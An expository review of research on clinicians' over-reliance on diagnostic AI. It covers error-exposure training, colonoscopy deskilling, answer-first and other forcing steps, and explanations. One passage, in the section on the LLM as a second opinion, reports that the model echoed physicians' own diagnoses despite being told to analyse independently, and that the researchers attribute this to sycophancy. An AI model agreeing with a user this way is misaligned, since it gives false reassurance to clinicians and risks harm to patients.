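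A suitable trial would randomise clinicians to take the course now or after the trial ends. Both groups would then diagnose the same cases, some alone and some with AI advice that is usually right and occasionally wrong. Comparing the groups when the advice is wrong would show how much the course reduces over-reliance, and comparing them when it is right would show whether the course makes clinicians reject good suggestions. The cases without AI would show whether the course had improved their diagnostic skills. Testing some clinicians several months later would show whether the effect lasts.

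The trial should also record the step at which clinicians go wrong, because each kind of failure calls for a different change to the course. BMJ Group (2025) describes a proposal for assessing medical students in which they accept, amend or reject an AI's output and justify the decision from primary sources. In a trial, this format would show whether clinicians failed to suspect a wrong answer, suspected it but didn't check, or checked it and still got the diagnosis wrong.

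Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose the course raises accuracy from 40% to 50% when the AI is wrong, and lowers it from 90% to 88% when the AI is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, researchers would need about 390 decisions with wrong advice in each group. To have the same chance of detecting the loss, they would need about 3,800 decisions with right advice in each group. With 130 clinicians per group, each clinician would judge three cases with wrong advice and 30 with right advice. In practice, each group would need somewhat more clinicians, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

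Detecting the small loss is worth this effort because it can outweigh the gain. A course that raises clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right reduces overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. A trial with only enough cases to detect the gain would make the same course look successful.

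## Practice with AI errors and keeping independent diagnostic skill

In a practice session, a radiologist can read scans on which an AI tool made real mistakes, find out at once whether she caught them, and start to learn which kinds of scans the AI is likely to get wrong. Experiments outside medicine suggest that such practice works better than a warning, at least for the kind of error people practised on. There seems to be no equivalent trial with clinicians. Such practice helps only if the clinician can still read a scan well without the AI.

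### A practice session, step by step

As a hypothetical example, a trainee reads 20 chest X-rays from patients whose diagnoses later tests confirmed. She takes four steps with each X-ray:

1. She writes down her own diagnosis. (Doing this during routine work is a separate remedy.)
2. She sees the AI's answer, which is wrong on four of the 20 X-rays.
3. She decides whether to keep her diagnosis or change it.
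4. She learns the true diagnosis, whether her first answer was right, and whether keeping or changing it was the right decision.

The last step covers the trainee's first and final answers because a mark on the final answer alone wouldn't show what she needs to practise. A trainee who was wrong at first and accepted a correct suggestion gets the same mark as one who was right all along, but only the first needs more practice at reading X-rays. A trainee who gave up a right answer for a wrong one needs practice at judging the AI's suggestions.

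The planted errors should preferably be mistakes the hospital's own tool has made. If the tool tends to miss small tumours behind the heart, trainees learn from those cases to look there, while invented errors could teach them to look in the wrong places. Trainees also need the 16 correct answers, especially those that contradict their first impression, to practise accepting good advice. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, they might learn to distrust the tool in general.

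### Experiments with planted failures

The best evidence for planting failures in training comes from process control, the supervision of automated plants. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute block.

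In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training.

The difference had disappeared when the aid missed another fault, three faults later. Of the students who had only received the warning, 22% overlooked it, compared with 18% of the others. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training. Practice therefore lets people learn from a simulated failure before they meet a real one, which in a hospital would affect a patient.

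Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

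This suggests that a radiology department's session built around false marks would not prepare readers for tumours that the AI leaves unmarked. A session needs both kinds of error, and perhaps every kind that the tool commonly makes.

The experiment was small, and the students in it were not clinicians. Training and testing took place on the same day, so it can't show whether the effect would last for weeks. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in either novices or experts.

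These findings are compatible if "simple practice" mostly means more time with a working system, which gives people more reason to trust it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second, and found that failures had stronger effects than time. Planted failures may therefore reduce over-reliance without preventing it, since even after practice about one student in five in the spacecraft experiment overlooked the fault that the aid had missed.

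### Why clinicians also need unaided skill

A fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at all the information they needed to prove the aid wrong, but had not drawn the right conclusion from it. A clinician can make the same mistake if she looks at the right area of a scan but can't tell a tumour from a blood vessel.

Suppose that a clinician rejects wrong advice with probability r and, having rejected it, reaches the right diagnosis with probability s. If she never gets the right diagnosis by accepting wrong advice, her accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong is

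r × s

If r is 0.5 and s is 0.6, she is right 30% of the time. Practice with errors might raise r to 0.7 and her accuracy to 42%. But if s meanwhile fell to 0.4 because she rarely worked alone, her accuracy would be 28%, slightly worse than before the practice. In reality, r also depends on skill, because a clinician who reads scans well is more likely to notice that the AI is wrong.

Experienced clinicians who use AI might lose their independent diagnostic skill (deskilling). Trainees might never acquire it, or might learn the AI's mistakes as facts. Medical educators call these two risks "never-skilling" and "mis-skilling". The evidence on trainees supports different conclusions from the evidence on experienced clinicians.

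### Medical students learning to diagnose lung cancer

For beginners, practising with AI can improve unaided diagnosis, at least in the short term. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a teaching hospital in China with 576 medical students who had no experience of diagnosing scans. After a one-hour lecture, the students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases and then judged whether each of 30 chest scans showed cancer. Surgery had confirmed that half of them did, and the AI was right on 25 of the 30.

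The first experiment randomly assigned 336 students to see the AI's output in the workshop, in the test, in both or in neither. The second randomly assigned 240 students to three groups. One used the AI on the first 15 scans, one saw it only in the workshop, in a reduced form that marked the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer, and one never had it. The experiment compared the groups on the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without AI. The last column of the table shows the change in recall, the share of cancers that students caught, compared with the group that never had AI.

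| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Accuracy | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, all 30 scans** | | | |
| No | No | 68% | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | −9 points |
| Yes | No | 71% | −5 points |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | +5 points |
| **Second experiment, last 15 scans, all unaided** | | | |
| No | No | 78% | – |
| No | First 15 scans only | 88% | +10 points |
| Yes, reduced form | No | 82% | +4 points |

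The 88% is the most striking result because students who had used the AI on 15 scans did better on the next 15 without it than students who had worked alone throughout. One likely reason is that the AI's answers, which were mostly right, acted as feedback. The paper describes no other feedback during the test, so students without AI were practising without learning whether they were right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI teaches better than an instructor who supplies the correct answers. It also tested students on the scans directly after the AI-assisted ones, so it can't show how years of working with AI would affect their skill.

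The results on wrong advice are less encouraging. Among students who had AI in the test, those who had also had it in the workshop followed its correct answers 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. But they followed its wrong answers about as often, 35% compared with 33%. Seeing the AI in the workshop reduced under-reliance but made no measurable difference to over-reliance. The AI gave each student only five wrong answers, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

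The instructors did not plant errors in the workshop, so the study did not test failure-exposure training. It suggests, though, that getting used to an AI tool is not enough to make people better at catching its mistakes. He and colleagues do not report how students without AI did on the five scans the AI got wrong, so it is unclear how many of those who followed a wrong answer would have been right alone.

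Students who had AI only in the test were more accurate than those who never had it because they raised fewer false alarms, but they also caught fewer cancers. Only students who had AI in both the workshop and the test improved on both measures, and their five-point gain in recall, the share of cancers caught, was not significant at the 5% level. If a hospital gave trainees an AI tool without teaching them to use it, their accuracy could rise while they missed more cancers.

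The researchers also simulated second opinions by taking the majority answer of three students. AI in the test alone raised individual accuracy by 7 percentage points and the accuracy of these panels by 13, from 70% to 83%. Panels gained more because students were less likely to make the same mistakes. A second reader catches few of the first reader's errors if both are wrong about the same scans.

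### Experienced doctors after working with AI

The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools help by marking possible growths on the screen.

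In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

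A plausible explanation is that the doctors had come to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for themselves. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* describes evidence from other fields that automated information can change where people look and make them cross-check less. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when the AI was on, but the experiment did not test what happens after the AI is switched off.

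The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI, because the study compared two periods that differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

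In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they take the camera out. If they inspected faster in the second period, they would have found less even without losing skill. Zhou also notes that the detection rate was well under the American target of 35% throughout, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher rates.

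Other details make the size of the loss uncertain. The largest fall, 12 points, was in the centre that started with the highest rate, as would happen if that centre's first three months had been unusually good by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so any real loss may have mostly involved less dangerous growths. The researchers described the work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics.

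Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group had already become worse. In their study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI tool arrived, and afterwards in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest a gain from AI, although both are below the original rate. Zhou replies that this explanation of the trial results is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

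A later and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

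| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of experience by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

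Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill limited to small polyps. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

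Experienced doctors may search less carefully when they switch between working with and without AI, but the evidence is too weak to say that they do. As Sánchez points out, the Polish study does not show that any loss is lasting or that it occurs in other specialties.

### Proposals for keeping the skill

Medical educators have proposed closer supervision for trainees who use AI. DEFT-AI, a script from 2025, sets out four steps for a conversation between a supervisor and a trainee. A supervisor could use it, for example, when a trainee has seen a woman with stomach pain, asked an LLM for help and settled on gallstones.

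- **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks how the trainee summed up the case and which diagnoses she considered. He also asks what she typed into the LLM and whether its answer added to her own reasoning or replaced it.
- **Evidence.** The trainee gives the findings for and against gallstones, and explains what she knows about the LLM's limits and why she trusted it here. The supervisor may ask her to present another case without AI, which shows whether she can manage alone.
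- **Feedback.** The trainee says what she missed and what she would do differently. The supervisor then comments on both her medical reasoning and her use of the LLM.
- **Teaching.** The supervisor fills the gaps that have come up. He might review the causes of stomach pain, or advise her to rely on her own judgement for risky or uncertain decisions and use the LLM more freely for routine ones.

The script's aim is sensible, because a correct final diagnosis does not show that the trainee could have reached it alone. But its designers offered it as a proposal and did not claim to have shown that it reduces over-reliance. It also takes up the supervisor's time and requires a supervisor who can diagnose the case without AI.

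Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without AI, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. They argue that some loss of practice is acceptable because doctors who leave part of a task to AI can give more attention to other parts, such as making sure they inspect the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-free sessions for trainees, together with formal tests of competence.

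The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that switching the AI off is enough. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule. If the fall in detection was real deskilling, this unaided work did not prevent it. However, it was routine work, and nobody told the doctors which adenomas they had missed.

Unaided practice may therefore need the same feedback as practice with AI errors. A doctor could review recorded examinations without AI, mark every growth she sees and then compare her marks with a panel's verdict. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors who use AI every day to have such sessions or not, then measuring their unaided detection a year later. The trial should also measure what share of the growths missed by the AI each group finds while using it, because a doctor could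 keep her unaided skill and still stop searching whenever the AI is on.

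## Asking clinicians to reason before accepting the AI's answer

Clinicians who diagnose well on their own can still miss an AI's mistake if they accept its answer before thinking about the case. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes them think first, such as a form that hides the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has typed her own. In some experiments these steps made people less likely to follow incorrect advice, but they also seem to make people less likely to follow correct advice. None of the trials below found that such a step improved decisions overall compared with showing the AI's answer.

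### How a forcing step works

Asking people to reason before they accept an answer predates diagnostic AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", or must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. The theory is that people make most decisions by fast mental shortcuts and reason slowly only when prompted. Shortcuts are a large part of expertise, and an experienced doctor uses them to recognise most common illnesses at a glance. But accepting an AI's answer because the tool is usually right is also a shortcut, and requiring clinicians to reason first interrupts it.

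A forcing step requires clinicians to reason at the moment of decision, before they accept the AI's answer, whereas a course is meant to change how they think in general. The main types of forcing step are listed below, each with a way it could fail.

| Step | What the clinician does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's answer and may revise | She types a guess to unlock the AI, or clings to her first answer |
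| Wait | Studies the case for a fixed time before the AI's answer appears | She does something else while she waits |
| Request the advice | Clicks a button if she wants the AI's answer | She clicks at once every time, or never clicks and misses good advice |
| Answer a question | Says, for example, whether the AI's answer could be wrong | She gives the same reply every time |
| Choose between diagnoses | Weighs two or more diagnoses, each with arguments for it | She picks a wrong one that sounds convincing |

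If a clinician answers first, the AI's answer also can't anchor her initial judgement, and her first answer leaves a record of whether the AI changed her mind for better or worse.

Evidence from medicine without AI is mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases, but a study by Sherbino found that training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases.

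### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing functions as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. Their 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians, because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. For each pictured meal, they had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace. On a quarter of the questions, its suggestion was wrong because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

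The task had six versions, and each participant worked with one or two of them. One version had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three each had a forcing step before the suggestion appeared. Participants had to give their own answer first in one, wait 30 seconds in another, and click a button in the third.

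| Share of participants' answers that named the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% if they had a forcing step. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. With any of them, people still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The benefit was also smaller on the full task, which required choosing the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to remove. On that task, the share who followed the AI's wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

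The forcing steps did not improve overall accuracy. A 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised it by nearly five points, but it rose by one. Participants with a forcing step must therefore have done worse when the AI was right, by roughly five points. By the net-change formula, a step with those effects lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 79% of the time. This threshold is approximate because it comes from rounded averages, but many diagnostic tools exceed it.

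Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the two that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and preference were only slightly lower for the forcing designs, and those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses between two versions of a tool based on staff preference may therefore choose the one that leads to more over-reliance.

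Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into a higher and a lower half. They conclude that forcing steps mainly helped the higher half. In that half, the share who followed wrong advice about which ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57%. In the lower half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the share of right answers on those questions rose by similar amounts, 21 points in the higher half and 17 in the lower. The halves differed more clearly only on the full task, where the gain was significant in the higher half but not in the lower. The experiment is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that the benefit depends on a person's willingness to think.

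The result did not hold in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Giving people less information to make them think harder can also be counterproductive. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Participants saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation reduced over-reliance compared with none, but the full explanation reduced it more.

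### Specialists who answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the answer-first step with 19 veterinary radiologists doing their normal kind of work. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of heart or lung disease. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional answer.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags reported 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. The gap came almost entirely from findings that the lead radiologist had not classed as critical. For critical findings, the figures were 65% and 67%. This may be because specialists already look carefully for critical findings, whatever the AI shows them.

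Agreeing with the AI less often improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it when the AI was right. The figures below cover the findings on which radiologists usually agree, so the answers treated as correct are most reliable for these findings.

| | AI shown from the start | Answer first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% | −2 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% | +4 points |

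With only 19 radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. If both are as large as measured, answering first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy was similar, at 91% when radiologists saw the AI's answer from the start and 90% when they answered first.

The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first may therefore anchor clinicians to their own first answer instead of the AI's.

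Primary care doctors and students in the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues also recorded an answer before seeing the AI's scores, but they gave up 54% of their right answers when the scores were wrong. The most likely reason they deferred more than the veterinary radiologists is that they were less confident in their first answers. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience in their specialty, while participants in the eardrum study often misjudged the photographs even without AI. If so, answering first protects clinicians least when they are most unsure and therefore most likely to defer.

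Clinicians who have committed to an answer may also judge the AI by whether it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Such a clinician will reject the AI's answer when it could correct her and feel reassured when it makes the same mistake she did.

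### An LLM as first or second opinion

The most detailed trial of whether the clinician or the LLM should go first grew out of a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 although it did much better alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that organisations could build ready-made prompts into clinical software so that physicians would not have to write their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea using a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

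The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones that Goh and colleagues had used. They answered in the same format as the physicians in Pakistan, with three possible diagnoses, a final choice and up to three next steps. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two workflows:

- **AI as first opinion (27 physicians).** The physician pasted in the vignette and saw the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before writing her own answers.
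- **AI as second opinion (43 physicians).** The physician wrote her answers with ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted them in with the vignette. After seeing the AI's analysis, she kept or revised her answers.

In both workflows, the AI could also produce a synthesis. This was a table that listed each diagnosis with a critique and showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it. For example, if a physician had suggested pneumonia and the AI a blood clot in the lung, the table would set out the findings for and against each. Second-opinion physicians saw the synthesis straight away, and first-opinion physicians could ask for it. Both groups could then ask the AI further questions.

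| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Second-opinion physicians, before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| The same physicians, after seeing it | 82% |
| First-opinion physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The two workflows did not differ significantly. The estimated difference was 3 points in favour of the AI going first (95% confidence interval from about 2 points against to 8 points in favour). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't rule out a smaller one that would matter to patients.

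First-opinion physicians scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. These decisions are the part of the score that matters most to a patient, but they were a secondary outcome, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

#### Where the 75% came from

The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% is the average of the second-opinion group's first answers, so the rise to 82% compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI. Some of the improvement may come from having a second chance to think about the case. Separating the two effects would require a group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

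Physicians who know they can revise later might also put less effort into their first answer, which would lower the baseline. This probably had little effect here, because the unaided physicians in the 2024 trial had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to tailoring the LLM for collaboration. But the improvement may also have occurred because every physician in the new trial pasted in the whole vignette and saw a full analysis, whereas those in 2024 used the chatbot however they chose. The new participants had also used LLMs more. The new trial can't show which feature helped, because no one in it used an ordinary chatbot and no one was assigned to work without the synthesis.

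#### Resistance to wrong advice

The trial can show little about over-reliance, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. As with the trained physicians in Pakistan, higher scores could reflect better judgement or only more willingness to accept the AI's answer. The order that produced higher scores in this trial could produce lower ones with a less accurate AI.

The second-opinion group provides some evidence of harm. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (36%) but fell in 12 (8%). The score fell by one point out of four in 11 of those 12 cases and by two points in the other. The paper does not report whether the AI was wrong in these cases, so some physicians may have misapplied good advice. The first-opinion group has no matching figure because its physicians recorded no answer before seeing the AI's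 analysis.

#### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

A second opinion is most valuable when it is independent. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but its output suggests that it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each workflow, they checked whether the AI's list contained all three diagnoses a physician had first proposed. It did in 48% of second-opinion cases, where the AI had received those diagnoses, and in 3% of first-opinion cases, where it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

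The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Sycophancy makes agreement between physician and AI much less reassuring. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and an independent AI 90% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they name the same wrong diagnosis one time in five. If they agree, their shared diagnosis is right about 99% of the time. If the AI instead copies the physician's diagnosis in half of all cases, a shared diagnosis is right only about 85% of the time, though the agreement looks the same to the physician.

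Software could keep the physician's answer from influencing the AI's by sending the AI only the vignette, storing its answer and only then combining the two. A written instruction telling the AI to ignore the physician's answer was evidently not enough. The physician could still answer first, as long as the AI doesn't receive her answer before producing its own.

### Asking whether the AI is right

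A simpler forcing step is to ask clinicians whether they think the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Every physician read 20 written cases based on real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a tool that questions patients on a tablet before they see the doctor. The list contained the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list.

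The physicians who answered the question were right in 41.5% of cases, while the others were right in 46%. The difference was not significant, and the confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. The trial provides no sign that the question helped, but it is too small to show that the question did harm. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that a suitable trial would need about 158 participants.

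The physicians' replies show why the question may have been ineffective.

| | Physician thought the right diagnosis was on the list | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| It was on the list | 87 | 13 |
| It was not on the list | 64 | 36 |

Physicians believed the right diagnosis was present in 64% of the cases where it was missing. The question required physicians to detect an error without giving them any means of doing so. Those who had to answer it afterwards estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, although this difference could also be due to chance.

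Physicians who judged the list correctly got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that better judgement of the AI could improve diagnosis. But knowing the diagnosis may instead make the AI easier to judge, because a physician who already knows that a patient has shingles can easily see whether shingles is on the list.

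A more specific question might work better. Sakamoto and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking doctors where the findings were inconsistent helped, but a general request to check their own diagnosis did not. For AI advice, this would mean asking "Which of this patient's findings does the AI's diagnosis fail to explain?" instead of "Is the AI right?" To answer, a physician has to look at the patient's findings again. Software could also ask the question only when the clinician disagrees with the AI, perhaps with a reminder of who is responsible for the decision.

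### Showing competing diagnoses

Another approach is to give clinicians a choice that they can't make by simply agreeing with the AI. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), call their version "judicial" because the clinician judges between two arguments. In one design, a single system presents two diagnoses and a case for each. In the other, each of two systems presents a case for a different diagnosis. For a patient with chest pain, one might present the case for a heart attack and the other the case for a tear in the aorta.

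In their study, medical students and clinicians in Milan diagnose ten cases, five with a single recommendation and then five with one of the judicial designs. The study measures accuracy and whether clinicians feel that the decision is their own. The 2025 paper reports no results because data collection was still under way. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that, because everyone uses the single recommendation first, any improvement with the judicial design could come from practice.

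Showing clinicians two competing diagnoses instead of one could easily reduce accuracy when the AI is good. Suppose the AI's single best diagnosis is right in 85% of cases, and a pair contains the right diagnosis in 95%. Clinicians who choose correctly between the two 80% of the time will be right in 76% of cases, fewer than if they had accepted the single diagnosis every time. They would need to choose correctly about 90% of the time to do as well. The design is therefore most promising where clinicians are good at telling two diagnoses apart once they have thought of both. The synthesis in the trial by Everett and colleagues similarly set the physician's diagnoses beside the AI's, but the trial did not test the effect of the synthesis separately.

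### Time, and the risk of routine

The extra time is modest in trials but depends on the task. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, second-opinion physicians took 57 seconds longer per case than first-opinion physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, on cases that took 10 to 12 minutes, and was statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor who used the tool for 20 patients a day would need another half hour. Fogliato and colleagues found no added time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual radiologists varied widely. A fixed wait adds the most time in fast work, where 30 seconds on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes.

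In emergencies, clinicians may have no time to fill in a form, but showing the AI's recommendation later can have a similar effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on time-critical care in which the AI's recommendations appeared at the end of each case. Participants had often made an initial decision by then, so they used the recommendation to check it. But their decisions did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw only the AI's summary of the patient's information.

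Clinicians may also learn to complete a forcing step without thinking. A busy doctor can unlock the AI by typing "viral infection" for every feverish child, or answer "yes" to every question about the AI's list. None of these trials lasted long enough to measure this habit. But in a one-hour session with a facilitator available to help, six of the 43 second-opinion physicians departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. Compliance will probably be worse on an ordinary working day.

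Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time, keep the step unusual enough to notice and avoid discouraging clinicians from accepting good advice. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of all cases but in only 60% of a risky tenth of them. Suppose also that a forcing step has the effects estimated from the meal experiment, raising accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowering it by 5 points when the AI is right. Using the step in every case would lower overall accuracy by 3.8 points. Using it only in the risky tenth would raise overall accuracy by about half a point, provided that the software can identify those cases in advance.

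## Explanations of the AI's answer

A forcing step makes clinicians think about a case but gives them no new information for judging the AI's answer. Explanations are meant to provide that information by showing why the AI reached its answer, so that clinicians can recognize a wrong answer from the bad reasoning behind it. In trials, explanations have seldom helped clinicians catch wrong answers, and fluent written ones made lay people more likely to accept such answers. The most promising explanations make a few specific claims that a clinician can check quickly, but there is little evidence yet on whether they reduce over-reliance.

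### How a bad reason could reveal a bad answer

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model rates patients with asthma as lower risk because those in its training data went to intensive care and received especially aggressive treatment. A doctor who sees only "low risk" might send an asthmatic patient home. If she also sees that asthma lowered the score, she will know that something is wrong.

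*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar flaw in a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, so its predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed.

Both reasons are short, the models actually used them, and any doctor can see what is wrong with them. The reasons behind a diagnosis are seldom so easy to judge. Both flaws also affect the whole model, so a team could find them before a hospital installs the tool, instead of relying on every doctor to notice them with every patient.

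### Local, global and written explanations

| Explanation | What a clinician might see when the AI's answer is "pneumonia" | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A box or coloured patch over the part of the X-ray that most influenced the answer | What the AI took that part to be |
| Global | A description of how the model works in general, such as the features it relies on or a typical image of pneumonia | Why it chose pneumonia for this patient |
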